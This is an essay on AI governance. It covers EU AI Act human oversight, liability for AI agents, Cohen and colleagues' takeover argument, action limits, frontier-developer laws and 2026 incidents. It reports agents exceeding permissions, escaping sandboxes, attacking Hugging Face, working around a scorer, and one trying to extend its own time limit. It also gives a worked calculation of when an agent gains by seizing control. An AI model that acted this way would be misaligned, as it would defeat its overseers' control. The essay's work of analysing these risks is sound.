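The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, interpret the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk. They don't explain how to carry out the oversight that Article 14 requires, but they do rule out two ways of avoiding it. According to Mondaq, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. It also can't split a hiring tool into several cooperating agents and claim that none of them makes the decision, because the draft treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

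General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft as covering chatbots and agents whose documentation doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, which would be a considerable expansion. But many agents do work that is on neither list. The agent that deleted a Meta director's emails was sorting a mailbox, and Replit's agent was building a prototype. The Act's high-risk rules would probably not have required a working stop button in either case. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

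Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, which give a rough way to judge the law's text for the systems it covers.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to override, reverse and stop the system, and the authority to use them | Actions that nobody can undo |
| Epistemic access | Information about the system's limits, plus competence and training | What share of errors an overseer should catch |
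| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | How many cases one person may review |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific | Bonuses for speed, or pressure to agree with the system |

The Act is therefore more specific about the overseer's powers than about her motives. Its treatment of automation bias is also rather weak, because it requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but a tired employee can be aware of it and still approve a wrong answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many files an employee must clear in a day.

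Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, though Data Protection Report noted in May 2026 that most were still in preparation. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own *Human oversight guideline*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, although a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to the job can do it.

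### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human oversight can do too little good and can also do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others let a machine advise but require that an official keep the discretion to decide. The most demanding require meaningful oversight by someone who understands the system and can overrule it.

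His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments accept risky algorithms on the understanding that a person will oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.
4. Oversight policies therefore make risky algorithms acceptable without supplying the protection that was supposed to justify them.

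Oversight depends mostly on the third step. People defer to wrong advice, for the reasons given earlier, and they also overrule good advice, sometimes because of their own prejudices. Explanations have not reliably fixed this. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had practiced for several rounds.

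However, the same article describes cases where oversight worked. People have taken over from self-driving cars in time, and child welfare workers have corrected an algorithm's bad advice. People can therefore oversee algorithms in some cases, but the evidence supports the claim that nobody should assume they can in a particular case without checking. This is enough to support most of Green's argument.

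A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that this denied him a fair process. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court accepted the program because the judge kept discretion over the sentence, but a judge who can't see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding when to ignore it.

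It is harder to show that oversight policies cause governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. An unreliable reviewer may be better than none if a police force would have bought the software anyway, but if the promise of review persuaded the city council to approve it, the public would have been safer without the promise. Green's examples make it believable that such promises win approval, but a survey of policies can't show how often this happens.

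Green proposes "institutional oversight," which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags possible fraud. It could give its caseworkers 200 old cases with known outcomes, including 40 that the software had wrongly flagged, and count how many of the 40 they cleared. If they cleared only 10, the office could hardly present their review as a safeguard for innocent claimants. It would have to redesign the review, find another safeguard or do without the software.

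This would address the fourth premise by replacing an assumption about overseers with a measurement. But caseworkers in a trial know that someone is watching them, and may be less careful six months later. The result would also apply only to the version of the software tested. Green designed the proposal for public bodies, which answer to voters. A private employer has no equivalent public to consult, although a regulator could still demand the evidence.

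### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has tested whether overseers correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To simulate doing a job, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. To simulate repaying a loan, each received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had performed as a worker or borrower.

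They used these results to train two types of recommendation system. The "fair" type assessed applicants on age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" type also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 474 had advice from the fair AI, 477 had advice from the generic one and 460 had no AI. The screen showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

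Despite the warning, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. Advice from the fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. Advice from the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

The professionals often ignored the AI's advice, so this wasn't simple automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, though people can reject advice often without checking it.

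Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations between pairs of applicants and 100 are wrong. An overseer who reverses 40 per cent of them, regardless of quality, corrects 40 of the wrong ones but makes 360 of the 900 right ones wrong. Wrong decisions rise from 100 to 420. The power to override helps only if the overseer is more likely to use it when the system is wrong.

An important limitation of the experiment is that it paid professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, with no payment for fairness. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. A recruiter who went along with the discriminatory AI may have been doing what the experiment rewarded, rather than failing to notice a problem.

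But that may not be so different from real work. The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance about when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. An employer could provide both, and Article 26 arguably requires the guidance as part of training and support. So the experiment is good evidence that a reviewer and a warning are not enough, but it doesn't show how overseers with proper training would perform under the Act.

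*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade publication HRD, describes a University of Washington experiment in which people were more willing to follow AI recommendations. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships hinted at the candidates' race. When the researchers supplied biased recommendations that imitated an AI's, participants' choices reflected the bias. Overseers may therefore follow a system too much in one setting and too little in another, which makes it difficult to write one rule that corrects both errors.

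### What the duty achieves even with a poor overseer

Some benefits of a legal duty do not depend on whether the overseer is alert. For example, providers must build a real means of stopping the system before they sell it. If Article 14 covered email agents, the Meta director should have been able to halt hers as soon as she noticed the deletions, though the rule would not have helped someone who had not noticed them.

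The duty to keep logs also lets an investigator compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern of discrimination that no reviewer could have seen in a single file. Without logs, an applicant who suspects discrimination can point only to her own rejection. But the six-month minimum may be too short. If a company screens job applicants with a system whose bad choices become obvious only after a year, and keeps its logs for only six months, the relevant ones will be gone. The Act does say that the period must suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on longer.

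A named overseer with authority also gives staff and customers someone to approach. Without one, a clerk in many organisations would tell the customer that the computer refused the loan and nobody can change the decision. Under Article 26, a deployer who has reason to suspect a serious risk must suspend the system, so a manager can't lawfully tell the overseer to ignore evidence of such a risk and keep the system running.

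Defenders of the Act can fairly add that it does not promise perfect oversight. Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, especially those that remain after providers have met other requirements, so the overseer is one safeguard among several. But stopping a system, keeping records and assigning responsibility mostly limit harm after someone has noticed a departure. They do much less to help a person notice it, which is the difficulty the fourth premise describes.

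### Blame and liability

Naming a responsible person can also wrongly protect the system and the company that built it, when the overseer takes the blame without having had much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture from a shop's camera. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had done too little to check the match, but blaming them drew attention away from the software and the decision to use it.

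The AI Act gives the individual overseer some protection from blame, because it places its duties on providers and deployers as organisations and doesn't make her answerable for the system. It also requires the deployer to give her authority and support. But her employer could still discipline her for missing an error in her three-hundredth file of the day, and the Act doesn't limit how many files she can be given.

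When an AI agent causes a loss, there may be no overseer close enough to blame. Suppose a shop's agent is meant to answer questions about orders, but it starts issuing refunds because customers then stop complaining. Someone has to bear the loss, even though the customers did nothing wrong, the shop never asked for refunds, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the shop.

Lawyers have long dealt with similar questions about human agents, such as employees and brokers. The principal, the person who appoints an agent, is generally bound by what the agent does within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. An agent who goes beyond that authority may be personally liable. An AI system has no money and no legal personality, so this last rule cannot apply to it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its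 own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a customer who had sued over the chatbot's wrong advice.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law and the economics of hiring to analyse AI agents. Like a human agent, an AI agent knows things its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to act, and may not be loyal. Principals usually handle these problems by offering incentives, monitoring the work and penalising misconduct, but these methods work less well on AI agents. It is unclear what it would mean to pay or punish an AI agent, and one that acts very fast, for reasons people can't interpret, is difficult to monitor. This weakens Robin Hanson's reassurance that people have always managed to employ experts who know more than they do. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal arrangements that make their activity visible and settle who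 is liable for it.

These arrangements are still incomplete. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, an analysis published by Just Security in December, Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A developer might escape liability because courts deciding negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and the developer can say that nobody chose the heuristic that caused it.

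That defence should not succeed automatically. A developer may be unable to predict a particular refund but still know that its agents often exceed their permission, as those in Zhang and colleagues' tests did. Foreseeing the general kind of harm may be enough to defeat the defence. Lawmakers could also impose strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not careless. This would give developers a reason to look for bad heuristics before customers find them, though it would make them pay for some failures that only the deployer could have prevented.

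### When an agent changes after approval

An overseer, regulator or customer may approve an agent that later becomes able to do much more. British regulators faced this problem in November 2026, when Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, wrote to ministers on 16 November. The Forum said it expects firms to meet the legal requirements before they launch a personal agent, and to assess later changes to the product against those requirements.

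The Competition and Markets Authority announced on 24 November that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions with regulators. The authority said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. Meta also voluntarily agreed to let the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, monitor Muse as it develops.

An update can change an agent's legal position even if its general purpose stays the same. If an assistant that explains a household's spending starts recommending loans, its provider might need authorisation as a credit broker. The Financial Conduct Authority holds that the need for authorisation depends on what the agent actually does. An agent that gains access to its user's inbox may start processing information about people who have never used the service. Legal 500 also lists reduced human oversight among the changes that can alter the legal analysis,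 so a company that removes a confirmation step to make its agent faster may need a fresh assessment.

Businesses that use someone else's agent could write the same principle into their contracts. A retailer might let an agent check the status of orders but require separate approval before it starts a return or requests a refund. The contract could also specify who may suspend a feature, what records each side can see, and who pays when the agent exceeds its permissions. In the example of the unwanted refunds, the clause on payment would settle whether the shop or its supplier pays without waiting for a court, but it would not necessarily settle claims from anyone else who suffered a loss.

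This approach is more realistic for agents than a single approval before launch, but it depends on someone recognising a relevant change. A contract can easily list changes such as a new data source or a missing confirmation step. However, a retrained model might have the same features and permissions as the old one but follow different heuristics, like the eye-disease models that differed only on images from a new type of camera. Companies could miss this if they reassess an agent only when its features change.

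## Proposals to restrict, test and audit what developers build

A duty of human oversight takes effect only once someone is using a system. If overseers often notice problems too late, governments can act sooner by stopping developers from building certain systems or making them show beforehand that a system is safe enough. The boldest proposal would ban a whole class of agents. Legislatures have passed much milder laws, which mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

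### A ban on some long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the case for a ban in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science* about long-term planning agents. The lead author, Michael Cohen, was then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors included the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article defines a long-term planning agent, as quoted by the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast who interviewed Cohen in September 2024, as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

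Cohen and colleagues argue in roughly these steps:

1. An agent that maximises long-term reward gets more of it if nobody can withhold it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has a strong incentive to deceive people and take them out of the loop, if it gets the opportunity. The same applies to long-term planning agents in general.
3. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in an agent that capable.
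4. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build such agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The incentive depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point of reward a day, and averages 0.9 while people control the reward. An attempt to seize control would take 20 days, during which it would earn nothing, and would succeed 95 per cent of the time. After a failed attempt, people would shut it down. Its expected rewards over T days are:

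leaving people in control: 0.9 × T

trying to seize control: 0.95 × (T − 20)

Over 30 days, the agent does better by leaving people in control (27 points against 9.5). Over 1,000 days, it does better by trying to take over (931 against 900), and the two options are equally good at 380 days. If a takeover attempt had less than a 90 per cent chance of success, it would never be worthwhile, however far ahead the agent planned. This is why the proposal targets agents that are both far-sighted and very capable.

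In the interview, Cohen also set out the assumptions behind an earlier version of the argument. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the process that delivers the reward. Experimenting with that process must not have extreme downsides for the agent, and a takeover must be possible. Cohen stressed that the argument is about what an agent of this kind would probably do, not which agents developers are likely to build.

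*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre, explains why testing is difficult. Testers want to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could, but they can't safely give it a real chance. They could simulate one, but an agent that recognises the simulation has a reason to behave well until people release it. Cohen pointed out that researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that such tricks work on the most advanced agents of the day, and the results would be irrelevant to the first agent that saw through them.

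He is right about that, but it means that good behaviour in tests could never count against his argument. Bad behaviour in tests is still informative, and current agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face, don't consistently hide it. The claim about testing therefore concerns systems that nobody has been able to study yet.

### Whether training produces reward maximisers

Alex Turner's theorem on power-seeking is often used to support arguments like this one, but his *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) disputes the argument's starting point. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, but the network need not represent reward or pursue it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computation led it to do so, and that computation may be about rubbish and bins. If the robot never tampers with its reward counter during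 training, the algorithm has no tampering to reinforce.

On this view, a trained system may be a collection of learned heuristics with no single aim. The CoinRun agent, which ran past its reward, fits this description well.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that training would still tend to favour reward-seeking, because in a complicated world an agent that tries to work out what earns reward, and keeps an open mind about the answer, should do better than one that doesn't. He called the language models of 2024 a hybrid, because they were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their strength from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning, so his argument is more relevant now than when he made it.

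The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for both sides. The agents' interest in the scorer looks a lot like pursuing a score for its own sake, but they could also have been applying a habit, learned in training, of working around broken tasks. An agent with only that habit could still do great damage, but it would be less likely to behave perfectly in every test and badly everywhere else, because that takes a consistent aim. Turner's objection therefore weakens the claim about testing as well as the claim about incentives, which also weakens the case for a ban over careful testing.

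### Drawing the boundary

Lawmakers who accepted the argument would still have to say which systems it covers. A coding agent, for example, starts as a model that predicts text. Its developer then trains it on tasks that take a few hours, and a customer gives it a project that takes a month. It isn't obvious that anyone designed it to prefer plans that serve a goal over a long period, even if it ends up doing so.

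Cohen proposed listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, estimating the computing power and kind of training needed to produce them, and banning long-term planning agents above that level. He accepted that this would ban some harmless systems, and thought better research could narrow the ban later. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a better imitation of a person is still only about as effective as a person. But he acknowledged that an imitator may need abilities well beyond a human's to predict human text accurately, and that a developer might be able to unlock them with further training.

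A ban would be easier to accept if developers had something else to build. *The loss of control of AI*, a March talk by Cohen (2026), listed pessimism, human imitation and myopia as possible solutions. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and a myopic one cares only about the near future, like the agents that MONA trains. All three appear to make a system less capable. A company or country that adopted them on its own might lose to one that didn't, so Cohen concluded that they will probably require international coordination.

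The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows how hard such a ban is to draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria for superintelligence include being able to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can break into secured systems, and coding agents arguably speed up AI research. The bill would cover systems that already exist if meeting any one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a regulator might be unable to show that it did until it had resisted being shut down.

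### Limits on how long an agent may act alone

Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a rough measure of danger. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training text

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion pieces of text, is estimated to have taken nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers generally use.

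Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that this measure is a poor fit for agents because much of their ability to reason comes from computation they do while working, after training. Limits on that computation would also be hard to apply, because several people can run the same agent in parallel and one run can reuse the results of another. An agent can also train on plans it found by a long search, then produce similar plans with very little computation.

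He therefore proposes to limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a person. In its simplest form, the rule is:

allow runs of T actions once there is enough evidence that all runs of T − 1 actions carry very low risk

A developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent may take alone and how long it may run before a person steps in, and would submit evidence that shorter runs have been safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent's release. An agent that controls machinery might be allowed a much shorter run than one that only writes documents.

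A regulator could count an agent's actions without understanding its reasons, which is an advantage over any method that depends on reading its plans. Getting evidence that longer runs are safe would be harder. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each step has about 500 billion possible runs of nine actions, so nobody could test them all before allowing a run of ten. If each extra step seems only slightly riskier than the last, a regulator might also approve a thousand extensions without finding an obvious place to stop.

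It is also unclear what counts as one action. An agent that writes a program and runs it has arguably taken one action, even if the program sends 10,000 emails. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but leaves the details open. When agents work together, he would count the whole group's actions. He has no solution for agents that begin to cooperate without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's agents did when they found they could leave messages in a shared software store.

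Osogami suggests that agents could count their own steps and stop at the limit. The counter would be safer in software the agent can't change, since Sakana AI's research agent tried to extend its own time limit. Even when a limit works, the work then returns to a person, who may be too tired to read the last run before approving the next.

Osogami intends his idea to slow the growth of autonomy and presents it as a baseline for others to improve. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, bases its limit on the kind of control people give up. The paper ranks systems on a scale that runs from programs in which a model's output has no effect on what happens next to agents that write and run new code without constraints set in advance by people. Mitchell and her colleagues examined the benefits and risks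 at each level and concluded that risks to people grow as people cede more control.

One example is from 1980, when American warning systems reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People compared different sources of warning and found that the alarm was false. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone checked.

The paper doesn't oppose agents in general, and its scale can be applied to today's products without forecasting what future ones could do. How the scale rates an agent depends heavily on the meaning of "constraints", since ordinary coding agents already write and run code, within limits that vary from strict to almost none. The paper also relies heavily on the people who keep control. Evidence of automation bias and approval fatigue suggests that an agent could nominally stay below the top level while its user approved everything it did.

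### Duties on developers

None of these limits is law. Current and upcoming rules for developers of the most powerful models let them build what they like but require them to disclose more about it.

| Law | Developers covered | What they must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The state's emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
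| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, on much the same test | A published safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual audits from 2028 | Auditors |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for new general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents and, for systemic-risk models, evaluations, risk reduction, security and serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

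SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer's framework must explain how the company handles models that get around oversight during internal use. Internal use matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

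The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. Lawyers could disagree about whether California's law required a report, though legislators would probably want to hear about such an incident.

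Under SB 53, the developer also writes its own framework, so a company can comply by publishing weak commitments and keeping them. If it publishes strong commitments and breaks them, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable by the state and protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the promised safeguards work.

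The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a research model kept within the company. European law is strongest when a company is about to release a model. The American laws are much weaker but cover more of what happens inside the company.

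### What an audit would measure

Lawmakers haven't settled how audits should check AI developers' claims. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his state was considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

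Schruers is right that "audit" covers very different things, though he has an interest in slowing such laws down. An auditor might check that a company has a safety plan, that staff follow it, or that the safeguards stop a determined agent. Only the last check, which is the most expensive, tests the fourth premise.

Auditing is harder still when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If an agent tries something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an auditor who examines 3,000 runs at random has only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 runs. An agent that recognises the audit could reduce the chance to almost nothing. Auditors can improve the odds by deliberately creating tempting situations, as the researchers who measured overstepping did, instead of waiting for them to arise in ordinary work.

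### Voluntary measures in 2026

After a summer of incidents, AI companies began to accept voluntary restraints. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

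The public learned of this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several more weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified this.

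OpenAI's pause led to real repairs and showed that a leading company can choose to stop. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to fix and when to restart, and it had a strong commercial reason to keep the pause short.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could make such decisions less private. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see internal models and logs that a visiting auditor would miss. The METR and Redwood review suggests this access is valuable, but an evaluator who finds a flaw needs a way to pause the work until the company fixes it.

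OpenAI has also called for developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries already require them for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. For an AI training run, the developer might argue that the model can't reach the internet, citing break-out tests and monitoring records. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer must justify continuing. But a safety case depends on the quality of its review, and the Hugging Face attack showed how easily a company can be wrong about isolation.

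The widest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee oversees the rest. The Accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

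Officials met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
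| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

In early December, most of the Accord was still a plan. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure the companies against. The controls are at least aimed at the right problem, because they include keeping models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways.

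### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The most developed proposal on frontier models was the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and require them to report incidents, undergo independent audits and continually assess safety. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest gap in the state laws is that they give officials no comparable power to stop a training run.

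The main dispute over Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill has been its effect on state AI laws. A draft they released in June would have blocked some of those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of what California, New York and Illinois require. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

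In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Representative Ro Khanna to introduce a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place.

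Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities in Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass. His administration has opposed even modest rules proposed by members of his own party. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

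### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think restriction is the wrong aim. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions had to adapt to them. Before a capable model runs a hospital, it usually has to perform well in less important work, so a system that badly misread its instructions would tend to fail where the damage was small.

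Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety can come mainly from the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can filter fraud whoever wrote it. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and, if it worked, would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies not making mistakes. They prefer resilience, which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyber-defences, which are useful whether or not extreme risks turn out to be real.

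The Hugging Face attack gives them some support. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own, so the victim's defences worked faster than the developer's oversight. Hugging Face also recovered. A rule about model training might have prevented the attack, but only if someone had foreseen the combination of impossible tasks and a shared software store.

The same case counts against their account of timing. The agents did their damage before any customer had the research model, so slow adoption by the rest of society did not delay it. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, argued that adoption isn't reliably slow either. Doctors and lawyers took up chatbots quickly, often before their institutions had decided whether they should. Jason Lemkin gave a coding agent access to a live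 database without waiting for years of evidence.

Resilience also works only when something is left to recover. It can deal with stolen code, bad loans and, if someone kept a copy, even deleted databases. It can't deal with the takeover that Cohen and his co-authors describe, because nobody would be in a position to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policy shouldn't rest on guesses about the probability of such an event, especially when the proposed restrictions have drawbacks and risks of their own. Readers who find a takeover very unlikely will agree with them, but those who give it even a few per cent will probably want some power to stop a training run.

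The two camps are closer on what to do first. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several members of the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Both sides agreed that AI alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems on their own, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile.
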